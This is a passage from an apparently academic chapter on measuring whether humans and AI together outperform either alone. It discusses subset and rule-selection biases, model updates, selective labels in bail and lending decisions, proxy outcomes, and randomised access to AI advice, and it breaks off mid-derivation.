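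### The same four questions among 952 and among 122

A study by Xu and colleagues, published in May 2026, shows how different a result can look on a subset of cases. They assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long texts, reasoning puzzles and the detection of deception. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer counted as the AI's. About 420 people recruited online supplied the human answers. They could search the web and use other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI entirely, so the "human alone" score does not measure strictly unaided performance.

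Several choices affected the result before any merging. Xu and colleagues looked for tasks on which AI does much better than laypeople, which leaves people less to correct. Some of the deception questions also put people at a disadvantage. In two of the three sources, a transcript counted as deceptive only if the original user had fallen for the deception, for example by giving up a correct answer. This left out attempts that users saw through, which probably made the transcripts harder for people to judge.

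Another choice slightly favoured complementarity. Xu and colleagues dropped 300 factual questions from the merging analysis because the AI got 98.3% of them right. If they had kept these questions and used the AI's answer for each, the gain from merging would have been about 0.35 points instead of 0.4.

That gain amounted to four of the 952 test questions. They had planned for 1,500 questions, based on *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an earlier fact-checking study in which merging raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The new gain was only a quarter as large, and Xu and colleagues estimate that, with 952 questions, the study had a 5.4% chance of detecting it.

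They also selected 191 questions on which the model was least confident, taking the bottom fifth of one source and the bottom tenth of each of the others. They collected answers from people with AI help only on these questions. Some people saw the model's two likeliest answers. Others worked on smaller questions that the model had created by splitting up the task, and the model then assembled a final answer. The researchers tested merging on 122 of the 191 questions. The table shows majority answers, with the best of three merging rules in each case.

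| | Full test set (952 questions) | Low-confidence subset (122 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 49.9% | 35.2% |
| AI alone | 68.9% | 37.7% |
| AI merged with unassisted answers | 69.3% | 41.8% |
| AI merged with answers from people who saw two AI answers | 69.3% | 41.0% |
| AI merged with answers built from smaller questions | 69.2% | 39.7% |

All three combinations beat both baselines on the subset, by 2 to 4 points over the AI. That looks far better than the result on the full test set. But judging by the published accuracies, the gain for people who saw two AI answers comes from the same four questions in both columns. Outside the subset, this combination always used the AI's answer, so no other question could contribute. Four questions are 3.3% of 122 and 0.4% of 952. More generally, if the AI decides every case outside the subset, then

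$$\text{overall gain over the AI} = (\text{subset's share of all cases}) \times (\text{gain within the subset})$$

The evidence for a gain within the subset is also weak. When Xu and colleagues analysed individual answers, all three combinations were significantly more accurate than both people and the AI, but none was when they analysed majority answers. The result for individual answers is hard to reconcile with the raw scores. In their statistical model, the difference between people (28.4%) and the AI (37.7%) was not significant, but the much smaller raw difference between the AI and the merged answers (39.1% to 39.7%) was large and significant. For majority answers, the largest gain over the AI was five questions. Even if merging had lost none of the questions the AI answered correctly, the exact two-sided *p*-value would be 0.06.

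### When a subset result is legitimate

A subset can support a claim of complementarity if the researchers fix it in advance, define it by something they know before the decision, and confine the claim to it. The low-confidence subset broadly meets these conditions. Xu and colleagues chose it before they collected any assisted answers, and an organisation could use the model's confidence in the same way to decide which cases to send to people. The researchers later found that inconsistent handling of ties had affected 14 questions. They kept the original subset because correcting it would have required new data.

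"Cases the AI gets wrong" is not a legitimate subset for this purpose, because nobody can identify those cases before deciding. People's accuracy on the AI's errors can help explain why a combination fails, as it did in the oversight study, but a hospital could not send its radiologists only the scans that the program has misread.

If a person and an AI answer independently, an organisation can see where they disagree and ask someone else to decide those cases. But the gain measured on the disputed cases alone will be larger than the gain across all cases. In the earlier example, the person gets 70 of 100 cases right and the AI gets 80, with independent errors. If the decisions are yes-or-no, they disagree in 38 cases, and the AI is right in 24 of these, or 63%. A tie-breaker who gets 70% of the disputed cases right beats the AI by almost 7 percentage points on those cases, but by only 2.6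 points across all 100.

If people see the AI's output before they decide, their response to it determines which cases end up as disagreements. Doctors who override an AI only when they feel sure may usually be right when they do. A study of only those cases would leave out the AI's errors that the doctors accepted.

Splitting the cases can also hide complementarity. Suppose a program is right on 90% of chest scans and 50% of bone scans, while a radiologist is right on 60% and 80%. If there are equal numbers of chest and bone scans, the program and the radiologist are each right 70% of the time overall. Sending the chest scans to the program and the bone scans to the radiologist raises this to 85%, so the combination is complementary. An evaluator who analysed each type of scan separately would find no complementarity, because the combination only matches the better of the two on each type.

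Xu and colleagues found hints of a similar division of labour. Among the questions that required searching for facts, people got 12 right that the AI got wrong, and all 12 needed only a single fact. The questions that the AI got right and people got wrong required connecting several facts. On transcripts from one of the deception sources, people noticed attempts to extract personal information, while the AI noticed suspicious links. These patterns came from looking at questions with known answers, so a rule based on them would need testing on new questions.

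### Picking the best rule on the test data

The bias from picking the best merging rule on the test data, which affected the oversight study, grows with the number of rules compared. Suppose every rule is exactly as accurate as the AI, and on 500 cases each corrects about 15 of the AI's errors and changes about 15 of its right answers to wrong ones. The measured gain of any one rule then has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. If the rules' measured gains are independent, the best of three will appear to beat the AI by 0.9 points on average, the best of ten by 1.7 and the best of twenty by 2.0. In practice, rules often choose the same answers, so their measured gains are correlated and the bias is smaller.

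On Xu and colleagues' full test set, the three rules for merging unassisted majority answers scored almost the same, between 69.2% and 69.3%. On the low-confidence subset, they scored 41.8%, 40.2% and 36.1%. The third score is below the AI's 37.7%, so whether this combination beat both baselines depends on which rule the researchers report.

Researchers can create the same bias by dropping whole datasets after seeing the results. Shi and colleagues withdrew two datasets they had already accepted. One was unrealistic and slowed raters down, and the other overlapped heavily with a dataset they kept. They disclosed the withdrawals because removing datasets after accepting them can make complementarity results impossible to reproduce. A dated list of the datasets, subsets and merging rules, written before anyone sees the scores, would let readers check for all of these problems.

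### A test mix unlike the one in use

Even if the evaluator chooses the cases and rules in advance, the mix of test cases may differ from everyday work. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) explains how a benchmark of mostly easy questions can show two models as nearly tied when they would differ clearly on the harder questions that matter to the user.

The mix can also decide whether a combination is complementary, as in this invented example:

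| | Routine scans | Hard scans | Test set (50% hard) | Everyday work (10% hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 90% | 70% | 80.0% | 88.0% |
| Program alone | 96% | 60% | 78.0% | 92.4% |
| Radiologist with the program | 93% | 78% | 85.5% | 91.5% |

On the test set, the radiologist with the program beats the better baseline by 5.5 points. In everyday work, the program does slightly better alone. If $h$ is the share of hard scans, each decision-maker's accuracy is

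$$(1-h) \times (\text{accuracy on routine scans}) + h \times (\text{accuracy on hard scans})$$

The combination beats both baselines only when more than one scan in seven is hard. If evaluators publish results for each type of scan, every hospital can do this calculation with its own mix. Separate results also reveal when a combination is complementary overall but fails for some groups, a possibility that Ferrario and colleagues point out.

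Reweighting the results can't account for types of scan that were missing from the test, and it assumes that people read a scan the same way whatever the mix of cases. A radiologist may be less alert to a hard scan when they see one a day than when half their scans are hard.

### How far a past result carries

Even a representative test covers only the model, people and cases of its time. To measure how much can change when a company updates its model, Xu and Wu asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably changed if the chance of a right answer moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

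After every update, performance was reliably better on some questions and reliably worse on others in all three benchmarks. On a test of following instructions, for example, updating GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average score by 1.9 points, but performance improved on 11.3% of the questions and got worse on 8.3%. The study involved no people, but its results suggest that an update can change which errors people need to catch. A user who has learned the old model's weaknesses may keep checking answers that are now reliable and accept others that no longer are.

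One run of each model is not enough to find these questions. When Xu and Wu compared single answers, they found 396 switches between right and wrong, but only 207 matched a reliable change in the same direction. An evaluator therefore needs to run both the old and the new model repeatedly to know whether the overlap between human and AI errors has changed.

A better AI can also end complementarity. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses this mathematically and finds that if the human and the AI have moderately overlapping information, complementarity is possible only while the AI's capability lies between two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, people misuse the AI's advice so much that it does more harm than good. Above the upper threshold, the AI does better alone than with a person.

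The people in a comparison can also change over time. *Human-AI Complementarity* reports a later round of its fact-checking experiment with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Their unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Merged answers were 90.3% accurate, still better than either the people or the AI alone, but the kind of AI assistance that had worked best earlier no longer produced a significant improvement.

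Both groups also need the same practice in comparisons that extend beyond a single study. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) argues that comparisons over time must let learning take place separately under each alternative. For example, a hospital would compare radiologists who have used the program for a year with radiologists who have worked without it for the same year.

### Past complementarity as a sign of reliability

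If the model, the people and the cases can all change, it is unclear how much a past gain should count. Ferrario and colleagues address this with *computational reliabilism*, the theory that someone is justified in accepting the output of a computational process if the process is reliable. Reliable here means that the process usually gives adequate results in the kinds of cases where people use it. They treat a person and an AI working together under a fixed procedure as one such process.

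Past complementarity is then one sign that the process is reliable. Other signs include stable accuracy across groups, testing that meets the standards of the field, training for users, and checks after each update. Ferrario and colleagues call complementarity "evidential rather than constitutive", meaning that it is evidence of reliability but not part of its definition.

Reliability doesn't require complementarity, because a person who always defers to a perfect AI gives reliable answers without ever beating it. Complementarity doesn't guarantee reliability either, since the gain may be tiny, unstable or require too many resources. Ferrario and colleagues give the example of a forensic examiner who compares voice recordings with the help of a software tool. Both are accurate and usually agree, so working together adds little, and the laboratory can be highly reliable with almost no complementarity.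 Each extra check takes up the examiner's time and can delay court cases.

To take account of such costs, they define a net gain:

$$\text{net gain} = \min(L_H, L_{AI}) - L_C - \lambda c$$

Here $c$ is the cost of working together, and $\lambda$ is the reduction in loss that the institution requires for each unit of cost. Suppose that combining a person with an AI cuts the average loss by 0.02 and takes four extra minutes per case. The combination is worthwhile for an institution that requires a reduction of 0.002 per minute, but not for one that requires 0.01.

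Someone could object that only the measured gain matters. A hospital choosing between the radiologist, the program and the two together should pick the option whose errors do the least harm, at an acceptable cost. Training and checks are valuable because they prevent errors, so their benefits should already appear in the measured loss. Ferrario and colleagues also don't say how much weight each sign should have, so a hospital could point to its training and documentation to defend a combination that does worse than the program alone.

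This objection seems right for choosing between the human, the machine and the combination on cases like those in the test. The net gain is a measured gain minus the costs. But a patient has to decide whether to trust a diagnosis, and a relative gain is not enough for that, since even an inaccurate combination can be complementary.

Ferrario and colleagues also argue that past complementarity supports the counterfactual claim that the process would have been less reliable if the person or the AI had acted alone. This follows only if the baselines were sound and the cases representative. A combined prediction can meet the definition of complementarity without supporting that claim if it is compared with an outdated AI score on filtered questions, or if it comes from whichever of ten merging rules happened to score best.

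The other signs of reliability are most useful when the hospital has no recent measurements. Just after an update, it can't yet know whether the old gain remains, but it can find out what the developer changed, rerun the program on old scans and warn radiologists about new weaknesses. These steps give it some reason to expect the gain to continue, but it should trust new paired results if they show that the gain has disappeared.

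## When the decision hides the outcome

Paired results are useful only if the evaluator can find out who was right, and sometimes the decision itself prevents this. If a judge detains a defendant until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. If a bank rejects a loan application, it never sees whether the applicant would have repaid. And if a doctor sends a patient home without testing for a heart attack, the hospital may never record that the patient had one.

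Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) formalised this for machine learning in *The Selective Labels Problem*, where "labels" are the recorded outcomes that evaluators treat as correct answers. Medical researchers had described the problem much earlier as "verification bias", the error in a test's measured accuracy when only selected patients receive the definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart attacks, cites work on this bias from 1983.

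Several people's choices can determine which outcomes appear in the data. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, note that a bank sees whether someone defaults only if it approves the loan and the applicant accepts the terms. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a similar situation in bail cases, where the judge may set an amount that the defendant may or may not pay. Some outcomes are missing because the defendant could not afford bail, even though the judge was willing to release them.

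### One hundred defendants with the same record

Suppose 100 defendants look identical in the recorded data, but the judge also sees information that wasn't recorded. She releases 60, of whom 6 (10%) reoffend. She detains the other 40, of whom 20 (50%) would have reoffended if released. If she had released everyone, 26 would have reoffended, so a model that predicts a 26% risk for each defendant is correct. But an evaluator who checks predictions only against the released defendants would conclude that this model overestimates the risk and that a model predicting 10% is exactly right.

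In the notation used earlier, $D = 1$ now means "detain" and $Y(0)$ is whether the defendant would reoffend if released. Then

$$P(Y(0)=1) = r + s\,\delta$$

where $r$ is the rate among the released, $s$ is the share detained, and $\delta$ is how much higher the rate would have been among the detained. Here it is 10% + 40% × 40 points = 26%. The data contain $r$ and $s$, but not $\delta$.

The missing outcomes can make either the judge or the model look better or worse than it is. Suppose the model recommends releasing all 100 because of its 10% prediction. The table shows how accurate the judge and the model would be at three possible rates among the detained.

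| Detained who would have reoffended | Judge, released only | Model, released only | Judge, all 100 | Model, all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 58% | 90% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 74% | 74% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 58% |

The scores on the released defendants are the same in every row, but the true difference ranges from 32 points in the model's favor to 32 points in the judge's. In the middle row, the two tie with 26 errors each, but the judge lets 6 people reoffend and detains 20 needlessly, while the model lets 26 reoffend and detains nobody. If a missed reoffender counts ten times as much as a needless detention, the judge's loss is 0.08 and the model's is 0.26.

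Even with both predictions recorded for every defendant, an evaluator can score a disagreement only when the judge released someone the model would have detained, because the outcome then shows who was right. When the judge detained someone the model would have released, the evaluator can't observe what that person would have done if released. The comparison therefore leaves out the judge's detentions, whether they were right or wrong.

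Comparing assisted with unaided judges is also difficult because the two groups may release different people. If the AI's advice only makes judges stricter, the people they release will probably reoffend less often. The judges could then look more accurate even though they are no better at telling who is dangerous. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the underlying difficulty that the data for judging a new decision system come from the system it would replace.

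### Assuming that the record explains the decision

The simplest repair is to assume that defendants with the same record are equally risky, whether the judge released or detained them. Statisticians call the outcomes "missing at random" given the record. The evaluator can then fill in each missing outcome from similar released defendants, or give each released defendant a weight of

$$\frac{1}{P(\text{released} \mid \text{record})}$$

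so that people from rarely released groups count for more. In the example, the judge released 60% of the defendants, so each released person counts as 1.67 people. The 6 who reoffended become 10 out of 100. The method returns the same wrong answer of 10%, because the judge used information that the record lacks.

Reweighting also needs every kind of defendant to have some chance of release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that this condition often fails. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If none of them are released, there are no outcomes to reweight, and a model can only extrapolate from other defendants.

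These two conditions are hard to meet together. The record is most likely to explain the decision when a bank follows a written rule, but a strict rule treats all similar applicants alike, so some kinds of applicant never get a loan. The method works best where similar cases received different decisions for reasons unrelated to the outcome, such as a temporary shortage of money to lend.

De-Arteaga and her co-authors suggest using experts' decisions to fill in missing outcomes. Where experts almost always make the decision that hides the outcome, the researchers treat that decision as correct. They tried this on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports to investigate. In a partly simulated version of the data, a model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on cases that workers confidently and correctly dismissed. This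 failure showed only when the researchers added those cases to the test. In the real data, adding them made little difference to the overall scores, probably because workers rarely dismissed calls so consistently.

This is a poor way to test for complementarity because it counts the humans as right on the added cases by assumption, so any disagreement by the AI on those cases is counted as an error. It may still be a sensible way to train a model.

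### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Another fix uses the fact that some judges release more people than others. If judges receive similar cases, a lenient judge's releases reveal outcomes for some people whom a stricter judge would have detained. Lakkaraju and colleagues use this in a method called *contraction*.

1. Take the defendants released by the most lenient judges, whose outcomes are known.
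2. Rank them with the model and hypothetically detain the riskiest, until the release rate has fallen to that of a stricter judge.
3. Compare the number who reoffended among those still released with the number among the stricter judge's releases.

Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 defendants at random:

| | Released | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 180 |
| Strict judge | 700 | 105 |
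| Lenient judge's releases, minus the 200 that the model ranks riskiest | 700 | 80 |

At the same release rate, the model's selections lead to 25 fewer reoffenders than the strict judge's decisions. Every outcome in the last row is known, because everyone in it was actually released.

However, the last row does not quite describe the AI alone, because it keeps the lenient judge's 100 detentions and the model might have released some of those people. Suppose the model's safest 700 out of the full 1,000 include 670 whom the lenient judge released, 74 of whom reoffended, and 30 whom she detained. We don't know whether those 30 would have reoffended, so the model's true total is between 74 and 104. Even the worst case is better than the strict judge's 105, but only by one. Rambachan and colleagues likewise describe the contraction estimate in general as a single point from a range of possible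 values.

Contraction also can't test a rule that releases more people than the most lenient judges do. And it depends on judges receiving similar cases, which fails if the lenient judges work on weekday mornings and the strict ones on Saturday nights. The evaluator can compare the recorded features of each judge's cases, but the defendants may still differ in ways that weren't recorded. A judge must also affect reoffending only through the choice to release or detain. If lenient judges send more of the people they release to drug treatment, fewer may reoffend because of the treatment.

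The best-known application is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018). They used about 758,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 and trained a model to predict who would fail to appear in court. They then divided the judges into five groups by leniency and found that the model could choose the additional people to detain better than the stricter groups had. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

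Their most quoted figures come from a simulation in which the model re-ranked all defendants. It cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with no change in the detention rate, or cut detentions by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures to appear. The simulation needed outcomes for defendants the judges had detained, so the researchers first assumed that they would behave like released defendants with the same record, then tested how the results changed if they were riskier. These figures therefore rely on a stronger assumption than the leniency comparison does.

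The study is strong evidence that the model alone could outperform the judges alone. Because the judges in New York did not have the model, the study does not show how well they would have done with its help.

### Bounds that allow for unrecorded factors

An evaluator who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can calculate a range. In the example with 100 defendants, anywhere from none to all of the 40 detained people could have reoffended if released, so the overall rate is between 6% and 46%. This range must contain the true rate of 26%, but it is too wide to settle most comparisons.

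Rambachan and colleagues narrow it by limiting how different the people with missing outcomes can be from similar people with recorded ones. One version says that the detained would have reoffended at between $\underline\Gamma$ and $\overline\Gamma$ times the rate $r$ of released defendants with the same record. The overall rate then lies between

$$r\,[1 + s(\underline\Gamma - 1)] \quad\text{and}\quad r\,[1 + s(\overline\Gamma - 1)]$$

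If the evaluator assumes that the detained are exactly as risky as the released, which is the "missing at random" assumption, the estimate is 10%. If the detained could be up to three times as risky, the range is 10% to 18%, which still excludes the true rate of 26%. The range reaches 26% only if the evaluator allows for the detained being five times as risky.

The evaluator cannot learn the right ratio from the data, but can work out how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example, the model's rule of releasing everyone is more accurate than the judge only if fewer than half of the detained would have reoffended, which means a ratio below 5. Readers can consider whether a judge could plausibly see enough in the courtroom to pick out people five times as risky as others with the same record. Rambachan and colleagues did this kind of analysis on personal loans at a large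 Australian bank. When they ignored unrecorded factors, a credit score seemed to be more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They then calculated how much the applicants without recorded outcomes would have to differ from the others for this gap to disappear.

A second outcome that is recorded for everyone can also narrow the range. A bank might not know whether a rejected mortgage applicant would have defaulted, but it may know whether that person defaulted on a credit card. Suppose 20% of rejected applicants defaulted on a card, and the two outcomes match for 90% of the applicants who got both a mortgage and a card. If the outcomes would also match for 90% of rejected applicants, their mortgage default rate would be between 10% and 30%, which is 10 points either side of the card rate. That assumption is the weak point, because rejected applicants might keep up with payments on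 a small card balance but fall behind on a large mortgage.

Random assignment of judges also gives bounds. With the lenient judge above, 180 of 1,000 defendants reoffended and 100 have no outcome, so the rate if everyone were released is between 18% and 28%. The strict judge's cases give a range of 10.5% to 40.5%. The two judges received similar defendants, so the true rate must lie in both ranges, and the evaluator can keep the overlap of 18% to 28%. The range narrows as the most lenient judge releases more defendants.

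#### Bounding the difference

Whether a combination beats a baseline depends on the difference between their scores. Both scores depend on the same missing outcomes, so calculating a separate range for each score and then comparing the ranges wastes information.

Suppose a judge detains 200 of 1,000 defendants. An algorithm would detain 150 of the same people, release the other 50, and detain 50 whom the judge released, 30 of whom reoffended. We don't know whether the 200 people the judge detained would have reoffended, so each accuracy score could fall anywhere in a range of 20 percentage points. If we treated the two ranges as unrelated, the algorithm could be anywhere from 19 points worse than the judge to 21 points better.

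But the 150 people whom both would detain affect the two scores equally. Only the 50 people whom the algorithm would release and the judge detained can change the difference. If $u$ of them would have reoffended, the algorithm's lead in correct decisions is

$$(30 - 20) + (50 - 2u) = 60 - 2u$$

The algorithm's lead is between −40 and 60 cases, or −4 to 6 percentage points. The algorithm is more accurate if fewer than 30 of the 50 would have reoffended. Pairing therefore shows which missing outcomes affect the comparison, though it doesn't reveal what they are.

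Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, apply the same principle to a harder problem. They study the *fairness–accuracy frontier*, the set of results where no other algorithm could be more accurate for either of two groups, or fairer between them, without doing worse in another respect. To decide whether an existing algorithm is on the frontier, an evaluator must compare it with every possible alternative, using the same assumption about the missing outcomes for each.

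This method measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how similar the rates of each decision are across the two groups. With these measures, it needs no assumption about why outcomes are missing. If the data rule out the existing algorithm, the method can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. If the data don't rule it out, the evaluator can conclude only that some possible set of missing outcomes would put the algorithm on the frontier, not that the algorithm is good. Assuming that outcomes are missing at random gives a single frontier instead of a range, but brings back the weakness of that assumption.

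Sometimes the evaluator can collect a few of the missing outcomes, for example by offering the definitive test to some patients who would not normally get it. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which derives bounds on a model's average loss in its worst cases, ranks groups of cases by how much uncertainty each new outcome would remove relative to the cost of collecting it. For the comparison above, the 50 disputed detentions would come first, and outcomes for the other 150 would add nothing.

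### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Many courts now give judges an algorithm's recommendation and let them overrule it. The court's records show every *override*, but checking how the overrides turned out is misleading. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) shows why and offers a better comparison.

The study covered 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Judges saw risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. They overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall. The outcome was pretrial misconduct, defined as failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime.

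In about half of the overrides, the judge was harsher than the algorithm and detained someone it would have released, so it is unknown whether that person would have committed misconduct if released. Outcomes are known for the lenient overrides. High-risk defendants released against the algorithm's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than low-risk defendants released in line with it. But the algorithm had already ranked them as riskier, so this difference alone does not show that the judges chose badly. That depends on whether the high-risk defendants they released were safer than the people the algorithm would have released instead. The judges may have detained those people, which would leave their outcomes unknown.

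Overrides also reflect judges' preferences and incentives, not just their skill. A judge who agrees with the algorithm's ranking but wants to release fewer people will overrule many of its recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that just before a vote, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in misconduct.

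The evaluator also cannot treat a judge's agreement with the algorithm as the judge's unaided opinion. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases.

#### Comparing at the same release rate

To separate skill from preference, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared those decisions with releasing the 80% who had the lowest risk scores. A judge who followed the algorithm's ranking would therefore perform as well as the algorithm, whatever release rate the judge preferred.

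The algorithm would release some people whom judges had detained, so the misconduct rate for its group was unknown. The researchers estimated it from differences in leniency between judges. For defendants below a given risk score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released, fitted a line, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. Repeating this for different scores gave the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at each release rate. Court schedules assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift and period, and the researchers adjusted for shift and period.

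At the same release rates, the judges' decisions produced 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, while 69% did worse than releasing people at random.

These shares are uncertain. The standard error on the 90% is 6.1 points, so the data are compatible with almost no judge beating the algorithm. The standard error on the 69% is 14.1 points, so most judges may not have done worse than chance. The average loss of 2.4 points is estimated much more precisely, with a standard error of 0.5. Differences between judges persisted from the first half of their cases to the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise, so they are unlikely to be only luck.

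The results depend on extending the line correctly. The extended line implies that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if everyone were released, compared with 15.9% of those the judges released. Since judges released 83% of defendants, only about 9% of the detained would have committed misconduct if released. This is the reverse of the example with 100 defendants, in which the judge detained the riskier people. The 9% figure is very imprecise, because a one-point error in the 14.7% changes it by about six points. A curved version of the line gave a lower overall rate of 13.5%, which would make the judges look worse.

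Using bounds instead shows how much the result depends on comparing judges of different leniency. If Angelova and colleagues assumed nothing about the detained defendants, anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges could have done worse than the algorithm. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate and assumed the worst case beyond it, the share was at least 87%. Little had to be assumed because some judges released everyone with a low risk score.

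The comparison also assumes that judges were trying to prevent the misconduct the researchers measured. The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only that misconduct. The results were also similar when the researchers looked only at missed court dates, only at new crimes, or at the estimated social cost of each offence.

Even if the top 10% of judges really did beat the algorithm, that would not establish complementarity, because all the judges saw its recommendations and the study has no score for them unaided. The New York results suggest that the typical judge alone would do worse than an algorithm, but the top 10% are not typical and might have done just as well without the recommendations.

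### When the recorded outcome is a proxy

Even a complete set of outcomes can be the wrong standard for comparing human and machine predictions. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ground(less) Truth* that people often judge something nobody can record directly, such as a patient's need for care, while models predict a measurable substitute, such as the cost of that care. They call the resulting errors "target variable bias" and found that few experiments on human–AI decisions examine them.

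*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from child-maltreatment hotlines. Workers decide whether a child may be at risk, while the model predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from the home. Removal is rarer, because many families can get other kinds of help. The researchers found cases that workers consistently treated as high risk but the model did not.

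Suppose a hotline receives 100 calls. A child is at risk in 30 of them, and the authorities will later remove the child in 10 of those. The worker correctly selects all 30 for investigation, and the model correctly predicts the 10 removals.

| | Accuracy at predicting removal | Accuracy at identifying risk |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | 80% | 100% |
| Model | 100% | 80% |

An evaluator who uses removals as the correct answers would conclude that the model is perfect and the worker adds only false alarms. An evaluator who uses risk instead would reach the opposite conclusion. Unlike a missing outcome, this error leaves no gap in the data for the evaluator to notice.

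A proxy can favour people too. When the "correct" diagnosis of a scan is the majority opinion of a panel of radiologists, a radiologist who shares the panel's habits has an advantage over a program that doesn't. Proxies can also be more accurate for some groups than for others. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on an algorithm that used healthcare costs to measure need. Black patients in the United States often incur lower costs than white patients who are equally ill, so the algorithm could give priority to healthier white patients.

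Scoring against several outcomes, as Angelova and colleagues did, shows whether the result depends on one of them, but it doesn't help if all the recorded outcomes leave out the same thing. Independent experts could also review a sample of full case files without knowing whether the human or the AI made each decision. Their judgement would be closer to what the workers are trying to assess, though they might still share the workers' prejudices. Experts can agree and be wrong, as De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge about their own proposal to train models on decisions that experts make consistently.

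### When treatment prevents the predicted event

Some decisions change the outcome without hiding it. A social worker's visit, for example, may make a child safer. If the child comes to no harm afterwards, the record looks the same whether the visit prevented harm or the child was never in danger.

Scoring predictions against recorded outcomes can penalise whoever acts on a good prediction. Suppose a doctor identifies 100 patients who may get worse, 50 of whom would do so without treatment. She treats all 100 and prevents 40 of the 50 cases, so only 10 patients get worse. An AI that nobody consults flags 100 other patients, whom the doctor doesn't treat, and 50 of them get worse. The doctor and the AI were equally good at spotting patients in danger, but the AI's warnings appear to be right five times as often.

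If earlier trials have measured the treatment's effect, the evaluator can try to undo it. Where treatment prevents a share $e$ of the bad outcomes,

$$\text{cases without treatment} = \frac{\text{cases observed with treatment}}{1 - e}$$

With 10 observed cases and $e = 80\%$, this gives the correct figure of 50. But it gives 33 if the evaluator believes $e$ is 70%, and 100 if they believe it is 90%. The correction becomes less reliable as the treatment becomes more effective. The effect in a trial also may not match the effect on the patients this doctor chose.

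A decision can also make a prediction come true. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect a patient in a coma not to recover, the patient's death will seem to confirm their prediction. An AI that predicted recovery will be marked wrong, although the patient never had the chance to recover. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) separates patients whose outcome is certain from those whose treatment left it uncertain. It scores predictions for the first group in the usual way and compares predictions for the second with experts' guesses about what would have happened.

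Such guesses are better than counting every death after withdrawal as a correct prediction. But if the experts are as pessimistic as the treating doctors, they will confirm the doctors' mistakes and count the AI's correct predictions of recovery as errors. An evaluator who uses these guesses to compare humans with AI should report results for the two groups separately and check whether the AI's disadvantage appears only where experts had to guess.

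## Randomising access to the AI

An evaluator can find out whether an AI's advice improves judges' decisions by choosing at random which cases come with the advice. The evaluator does not need to know what the detained defendants would have done if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who published the final version of their framework in September 2025, proved that this design gives the difference in errors between assisted and unaided judges, even though the same data are not enough to calculate either group's error rate.

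For each case, the experiment randomises whether the judge sees the AI's recommendation ($Z = 1$) or not ($Z = 0$). The judge makes the final decision either way, so a court can run the experiment even where the law requires a human to decide. As before, $D = 1$ means "detain" and $Y(0)$ is whether the defendant would reoffend if released.

The proof needs three conditions. Assignment must be random, so that the two groups of defendants are alike on average. The recommendation must not affect what a defendant does except through the judge's decision, so defendants shouldn't know whether the judge saw it. And showing the recommendation in one case must not change the judge's decision in another. The proof requires no assumption about why judges detain people, so judges can use information that the researchers never see.

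### Why the difference is known when the error rates are not

A false negative is a released defendant who reoffends, and the court can count these in both groups. It can't count false positives, the detained defendants who would have stayed out of trouble. But it can work out how many more there are in one group than in the other:

1. Every defendant who would stay out of trouble if released is either released, which is a true negative, or detained, which is a false positive.
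2. Random assignment makes the share of such defendants the same in both groups, apart from chance.
3. If assisted judges release fewer of them, they must therefore detain that many more.

Write $FP_1$ and $TN_1$ for the shares of false positives and true negatives among the assisted judges' cases, and $FP_0$ and $TN_0$ for the unaided judges' cases. Then

$$FP_1 + TN_1 = FP_0 + TN_0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad FP_1 - FP_0 = -(TN_1 - TN_0)$$

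With $FN$ for false negatives and $\ell$ for the cost of a false positive relative to a false negative, the difference in loss is

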